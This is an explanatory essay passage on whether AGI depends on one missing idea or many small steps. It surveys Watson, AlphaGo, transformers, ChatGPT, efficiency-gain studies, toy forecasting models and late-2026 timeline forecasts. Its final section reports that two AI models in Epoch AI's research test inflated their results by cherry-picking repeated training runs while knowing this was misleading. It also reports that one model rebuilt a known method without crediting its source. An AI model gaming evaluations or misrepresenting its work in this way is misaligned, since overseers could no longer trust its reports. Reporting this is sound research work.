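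Hanson's example of progress by small contributions was Watson, the IBM program that beat two champions of the American quiz show Jeopardy! in February 2011. Watson first worked out what kind of answer a clue needed. It then searched its stored texts for possible answers, often hundreds, and scored each one on many criteria, such as whether it was the right kind of thing and whether the dates fitted. A statistical model trained on old clues combined the scores into a confidence score, and Watson pressed the buzzer only if that was high enough. IBM's team used more than a hundred techniques. The weighting sometimes went wrong. In the category "U.S. Cities", Watson answered Toronto, partly because it had learned from old games that category names are an unreliable guide to the answer.

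No single discovery made Watson possible, so it supports Hanson's view about as well as one system can. It is weaker evidence about AGI, because Watson could do little besides answer quiz questions, and the language models that replaced such systems have far fewer separate parts.

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, had fewer components. One neural network suggested promising moves, and another estimated who was winning. A tree search, which explores possible continuations move by move, used both networks along with quick simulated games played to the end. DeepMind tested the program with parts removed and rated each version on a scale where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. The complete program running on one machine had a rating of about 2,890. Its rating was about 2,420 without the network that judged positions and about 2,180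 without the simulated games. The network that suggested moves had a rating of about 1,520 by itself.

AlphaGo's parts therefore helped one another considerably, but its successor needed fewer of them. In 2017 AlphaGo Zero merged the two networks into one, dropped the simulated games and learned without human games. After three days, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. Yudkowsky took this as a sign that centuries of human Go knowledge had counted for little. But AlphaGo Zero still needed the tree search, without which its rating fell from about 5,190 to 3,060. DeepMind also credited about 600 rating points to a network design borrowed from image recognition and roughly 600 more to merging the networks. The first program to solve a problem can thus make the solution look more complicated than it needs to be, although the simpler solution may be hard to find without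 that first program.

The transformer, which eight Google researchers introduced in 2017, also came partly from leaving something out. Most language programs then used recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and keep a running summary. Since 2014 researchers had improved them with attention, a way for the network to look back at particular words. Attention gives every word in a passage a score for its relevance to the word being processed, then turns the scores into shares:

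share of a word = e^(its score) / total of e^(score) over all the words

In the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", if "trophy" scores 3, "suitcase" scores 1 and the other words hardly count, the network's representation of "it" draws 88 per cent from "trophy" and 12 per cent from "suitcase".

The Google team removed the running summary and relied on attention. Attention alone does not track word order, so they added a signal for each word's position. They also used two recent techniques for keeping deep networks trainable. The transformer's main advantage was speed, because it can process all the words of a training text at once, which suits chips that do thousands of calculations in parallel. Their larger translation model beat the best earlier systems after three and a half days of training on eight such chips. Nearly every part of the transformer was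 already known, which fits the view that the parts of general intelligence already exist. Someone who thinks a breakthrough is missing can reply that the new idea was to see that the other parts would work without recurrence, which nobody had expected.

ChatGPT, released in November 2022, added even less that was new. OpenAI started from an existing language model and trained it further on people's judgements. In the version of this method OpenAI had described earlier that year, people wrote good answers for the model to imitate, then ranked several of the model's own answers to the same request. A second network learned to predict these rankings, and reinforcement learning adjusted the model towards answers that it scored highly. Paul Christiano and others had published the basic technique in 2017, when they used it to teach a simulated robot to do backflips.

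The additional training used less than 2 per cent as much computation as the original training of GPT-3. Yet people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the ordinary GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times as large. OpenAI had already been selling access to similar models for most of the year when it released ChatGPT, which looked to the public like a sudden leap and reached an estimated 100 million users in about two months.

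### Dividing up the gains in efficiency

Four famous systems are a small and biased sample. A more systematic approach is to measure how much computation each innovation saves, which researchers call its compute-equivalent gain. If a new method needs a tenth of the computation to train a model to the same standard, its gain is 10. An influential estimate from 2024 put the total gain for language models between 2012 and 2023 at about 22,000.

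In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify which innovations had made AI training more efficient. They trained small transformers, each with one modern component replaced by an older version, and measured how much more computation each model needed. Most of the modern components reduced the computation needed by a factor of less than 2. Multiplying the separate gains gave a factor of 21.7, but the components together gave only 7.9, so some of the improvements overlapped.

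The researchers then trained models of different sizes and found that the advantage of one innovation grew with scale. They compared the transformer with the LSTM, the standard recurrent network before it. At one level of performance, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation, and at a more demanding level it needed 29 times as much. Extended to the training budgets of 2023, the results gave these gains:

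| Innovation | Gain at 2023 scale | Share of the total, on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTM to early transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and amount of text | 3.7 | 16% |
| All the others they counted | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | 100% |

The shares are measured on a logarithmic scale because the gains multiply. The second innovation corrected the mistake of following a 2020 analysis that favoured very large models. A 2022 study showed that developers should increase the amount of training text as fast as model size.

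These figures support Yudkowsky more than Hanson. A single design change produced nearly three-quarters of the measured progress, and Gundlach and colleagues conclude that progress has come in rare jumps separated by long periods of refinement. But the transformer was built mostly from known parts, so the result doesn't show that the progress required a new principle.

The calculation is also uncertain. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and the researchers projected their results to training budgets many thousands of times larger, so a small error in how fast the transformer's advantage grows would change the 352 considerably. Their total also falls short of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5. The gap could be due to better training data or to many small innovations they did not test, but they cite an argument that 22,000 is about ten times too high, which would leave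 no gap to explain. The method measures only savings in the initial training, so it largely misses the human feedback that made ChatGPT useful.

The study shows that a smooth trend need not come from a stream of new ideas. Developers' computing budgets grew about fourfold a year. If they had used one modern transformer design throughout and changed only its size, its efficiency would have appeared to improve by about 63 per cent a year when measured against an LSTM, but not at all when measured against an ordinary transformer. Hanson's steady progress could therefore come from one large idea whose benefits grow as computers get bigger.

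*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the finding about scale but suggests another explanation, that researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because companies were building ever larger models. With fixed budgets, researchers might have looked for and found different improvements. Either way, an important idea can look unimpressive until somebody tries it on a large enough model.

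### What the number of ideas does to a forecast

A toy model shows why the number of missing ideas matters for dates. Its numbers are invented. Suppose that AGI needs one more idea, that the idea is equally likely to turn up in any month, and that the average wait is 10 years. The chance that somebody finds it within t years is

1 − e^(−t/10)

This gives an 18 per cent chance of success within two years and a 14 per cent chance that it will take more than 20. Suppose instead that AGI needs 25 equal steps, one after another, each with an average wait of about five months. The average total wait is still 10 years, but short and long waits partly cancel out, so the total is much easier to predict.

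| Ideas or steps needed | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 years | 6.9 years | 23 years |
| 2 | 2.7 years | 8.4 years | 19.4 years |
| 5 | 4.9 years | 9.3 years | 16 years |
| 25 | 7.5 years | 9.9 years | 12.6 years |

Demis Hassabis's estimate of one or two more breakthroughs would fall in the first two rows. In those rows, even someone who knew the average wait exactly could say little about the date.

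Trend lines are useful in the last row. After five years, a forecaster would probably have seen 12 or 13 steps completed and could expect the rest to take about five more years. If only one idea is missing, a forecaster learns almost nothing from five years without it, and the expected wait is still 10 years. Meanwhile, other measures might rise as models got better at everything that didn't depend on the idea, and a forecaster who extended those trends would make a confident but wrong prediction.

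The real range for 25 steps would be wider than the table suggests, because one cause, such as a shortage of chips, could delay many steps at once. Nobody knows the average wait either. And a forecaster usually doesn't know which row applies. Say that a trend implies an 80 per cent chance of AGI within two years if no idea is missing. Someone who sees a 30 per cent chance that one idea is missing, with an average wait of 10 years, should lower the forecast to about 60 per cent:

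0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.18 × 0.8 ≈ 0.60

### Forecasts in late 2026

The earliest dates among prominent forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, a small research group. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in November that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. The term roughly means an AI that a company would rather keep than a team of the best human researchers. The forecasters also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028, which is a stricter standard than most definitions of AGI.

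They reached the first date in several ways:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend recent gains in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how far AI has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in speed-up for each point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
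| Run the group's full model, keeping only runs that match the latest speed-up | February 2027 |

All of these methods extrapolate a trend, and they assume either that no essential idea is missing or that increasingly automated research will find it in time. Several also rely on information from one company, Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if their sources were independent.

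The most important evidence was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI itself caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. METR's staff had unusual access to internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, so outsiders can't check their reasoning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the scores of public models alone are consistent with a single jump at Anthropic's Mythos model and otherwise no change of pace. Only the scores of unreleased models show a general acceleration.

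The group's dates have moved a good deal. In April, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an earlier milestone, the automation of programming, from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) changed little in their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* but admitted to "huge weaknesses" in their original method, which extrapolated the length of the programming tasks that models can complete. Nobody knew what length would amount to full automation. At that time, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, gave the acceleration that METR's report implied for November less than a 4 per cent chance. The group deserves credit for publishing such misses, but a forecast that one report can move so far should have wide error bars.

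The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, gives a longer record. Epoch AI found that the best score rose by 14 points a year after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, while non-reasoning models improved by 6 points a year. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI dated the speedup to April 2024, when the rate rose from about 8 points a year to about 15. Extending the old trend would therefore have predicted only about half of the progress that followed, apparently because one new training method changed the slope. A trend in AI progress includes the effects of ideas people found along the way, so extending it assumes that they will keep finding ideas at least as good.

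No score on the index corresponds to AGI, either. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

Many researchers were much more sceptical in early 2025. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed 475 people, mostly academics, and 76 per cent thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. Someone who thought AGI mainly needed better integration could have given the same answer, although the result is often taken as support for the missing-idea view. AAAI ran the survey before most of the results that now make short forecasts plausible, and did not ask respondents when they expected AGI.

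### Could AI supply the missing idea?

If AI can do research, a missing idea might delay AGI only briefly. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe Epoch AI's direct test of whether it can. Epoch AI gave two models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, a strong existing training method and asked each to invent a better one. Each model had 3,000 hours on a specialised chip and no internet access. Epoch AI compared the results with a recent human invention that neither model had seen.

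*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a way to train a model using more detailed feedback. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model that writes a faulty program may receive only a signal that it failed. The new method also gives the model feedback such as an error message, then recalculates how likely each piece of its original answer would be given that feedback. Training moves the model's original probabilities towards the recalculated ones. Because the model doesn't have to write a new answer, using the feedback adds little computation.

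Neither model's method came close to matching the human one. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of the human method's improvement, but it made training much slower, and at equal running times it achieved 15 per cent. Even that improvement seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement.

Both models also made their results look better than they were by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best scores. If chance typically moves a score up or down by a point, the best of ten runs will beat the method's true average by about 1.5 points, even if the method is worthless. The models' working shows they knew this was misleading. Fable 5 described its repeated runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model being trained).

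The training data of two newer models probably included the human method, but neither model fully matched it. GPT-6 Astra did best by partly rebuilding the method, without acknowledging where it came from. Fable 5.1 tried to build it and gave up after several bad results. So these models had trouble both finding a new idea and getting a known one to work.

This was one task with a modest budget, and Owen and Bye note that models a year earlier would have done far worse. The result also fits METR's estimate better than it first appears, because an AI that writes code and runs experiments quickly can greatly speed up a company's research even if people still supply most of the new ideas. This speedup would help most if AGI needs many small steps. If AGI needs one idea, faster experiments help only as far as they speed up the search for it. In the toy model, doubling the speed of that search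 would cut the average wait from 10 years to 5, with a 10th to 90th percentile range of about six months to 11.5 years.

Models have done better in mathematics, where Lean rejects a false step at once, whereas a new training method may take days of computation to test and still give an ambiguous score. The human method was also a modest combination of known techniques, while Deutsch expects the missing idea to be one of the best ever. If he is right that current programs can't create explanations, they can't reason their way to the idea that would give them that ability. They might still find it by trial and error, as evolution did, if they could run enough trials and recognise a success, which neither Fable 5 nor Sol did honestly in Epoch's test.
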